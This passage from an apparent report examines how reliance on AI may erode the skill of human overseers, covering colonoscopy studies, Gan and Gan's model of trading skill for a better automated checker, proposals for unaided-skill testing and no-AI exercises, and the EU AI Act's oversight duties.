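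The colonoscopy studies come closest to such a test, and only one of the three found a decline. They may understate the danger from agents, since the doctors still performed every procedure and had help only with spotting polyps. People who supervise an agent can stop doing the task altogether. Shen and Tamkin's results support the claim that reliance on AI can stop people from learning, but half of the AI users whose recordings they sorted learned about as much as people who worked without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people writing essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. This shows that they thought less, or differently, during the task, not that they became worse at writing. None of these studies tested the feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

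Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument is good, but the second would be more persuasive with evidence on how quickly people learn to supervise a new system. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better explanations from the AI would be enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust the system more when it provides them.

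Their remedies are sensible even if the general claim is too strong. Organizations could have people regularly do the task without AI, or rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Managers could plant known errors in an agent's output, and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might misuse it.

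### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Skill may also decline because an organization has decided not to pay for it. Gan and Gan model an organization that uses an automated checker to help find errors, such as a company that reviews changes to its software. Although the organization foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, it may choose to keep less human skill if it gets a better checker.

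Three sources of evidence help to detect an error in this model: basic checks that need no special training, human skill and the automated checker. Together they add up to the square of the organization's sensitivity, d′:

d′² = basic checks + skill + checker

Basic checks contribute 0.25. If the organization accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the chance of detecting an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

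Suppose a very good checker contributes 16 to d′², and the organization has let skill fall to 0.48 after a long period without interruptions. Then d′² is 16.73, d′ is 4.09, and the organization detects 99.3 per cent of errors. If the checker fails, d′² drops to 0.73 and detection to 21.5 per cent. With a weaker checker that contributes only 2.25, the organization keeps skill at 5.12. It then detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when the checker first fails.

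| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while the checker works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the quality of the checkers to illustrate the argument, and a "period" in the model has no fixed length.

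The organization with the best checker gives up practice because extra skill adds little on an ordinary day. Raising skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would add about 0.2 percentage points to its detection rate while the checker works. With the weakest checker, the same increase would add about ten percentage points. Practice also slows the work, because people are slower than the machine. This organization keeps a little training, since the first units take few resources, but no routine practice.

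This choice is defensible. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. During interruptions, the organization with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. Whether the overall average or performance during interruptions matters more depends on how much harm an error does and whether errors are more common when the checker is down. For example, a software change that disables the checker might well also introduce errors.

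The length of each interruption matters, as well as the total duration. A checker that is down a fifth of the time may fail often and briefly, or rarely and for long periods. In a long interruption, training that begins at the start can still be useful before the end. In the model, longer interruptions make the first unit of skill more valuable while the checker is down and less valuable while it works, which is when the organization would have to pay for that skill in advance.

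An organization can also require that people always be able to detect a minimum share of errors without the checker. A minimum of 50 per cent would cost the organization with the best checker about 15 per cent more than its cheapest policy, and the other two nothing extra. A cheaper response is to accept more false alarms during an interruption. If staff at the organization with the best checker flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, they detect 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails instead of 21.5, with no more skill. Someone then has to deal with the extra flags, or the work has to wait.

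An organization can't rely on retraining people after the checker has failed, because training takes time to have an effect. Gan and Gan give a separate example in which an organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to help. If it starts at 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the organization must start with 1 / *q*^(*L* − 1) times the required level. It can start with less if trained people are already on their way, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps skills up.

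How far this applies to real workplaces depends on whether unused skill fades. If the Norwegian and Japanese results are right, it may hardly fade in colonoscopy, at least while doctors keep doing the procedures. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the mechanism would then be weak. They also assume that people and the checker provide separate evidence, so that one can replace the other. Some tools instead make an expert more valuable, because only an expert can interpret what they find. In the model, everybody notices the interruption. But FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently in 2003, and an organization that does not know its checker has failed won't start rebuilding its skills.

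### Testing whether people can manage without AI

Gan and Gan propose measuring unaided skill directly. An organization would give its reviewers new cases, some with planted errors, and have them work with and without the checker. It would count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. It would also score the checker alone. If people with the checker do worse than the model predicts from their separate scores, they may be deferring to it or not using all of its evidence. A fall in the checker's score over time would reveal a silent failure.

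Such tests need many cases. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can show whether a team is far below the standard it needs, but it is not precise enough to detect the skill lost over a single period in the model. A small team would have to combine results from many people or test over longer intervals. Keeping AI out of the test can also be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people were not using AI.

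To find out whether AI causes a decline, Gan and Gan suggest giving teams a checker at different times, in random order, and testing everyone's unaided skill throughout. Teams still waiting for the checker would provide a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked. Organizations could also borrow from the rules for reactor operators and require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls short.

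A broader proposal is that an institution should show it can run its essential work without AI for a set time, such as 72 hours. Before the exercise, it would decide what should trigger the switch, who may order it, and which information staff would lose. During the exercise, it would measure how long staff take to get the work under control and how many errors they make. Afterwards, it would bring the AI back as an adviser at first, so that staff could compare the AI's decisions with their own.

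An exercise like this would expose missing passwords, forgotten procedures and junior staff who have never worked without the software. It would not necessarily reveal a loss of skill. A colonoscopy clinic could switch off its detection software for three days and complete every procedure on time. If its doctors missed more adenomas, nobody would notice, because a missed adenoma has no visible effect that day. To detect this, the clinic would need detection rates from hundreds of procedures. Because staff would know about the shutdown in advance, the exercise would also give them no practice at noticing a failure. Where a mistake could injure someone, it is better to start with a simulation than a live shutdown.

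### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the risks of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that provide these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits and monitor it for unexpected behaviour. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

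Article 26 applies to the organizations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither set of duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force from 27 July postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. National Law Review notes that these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Colonoscopy software would probably come under the later date if it counts as high-risk. An ordinary programming assistant does not obviously belong in either group, so the act may require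 nothing of the people who check the code it writes.

The act requires competence, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't explain how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could cope if part of the system were unavailable. A hospital could appoint a doctor with 28 years of experience, the average at the Polish centres, and never test how well that doctor performs without the software.

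The duty to enable awareness of automation bias also offers limited protection, because overseers who know about the bias can still accept a wrong answer. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions had not prevented it, even among experts. National regulators could fill part of the gap by asking for results from unaided tests, and so could Europe's standards bodies in the technical standards they are writing. One of these standards, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, but most of the others are still in development.
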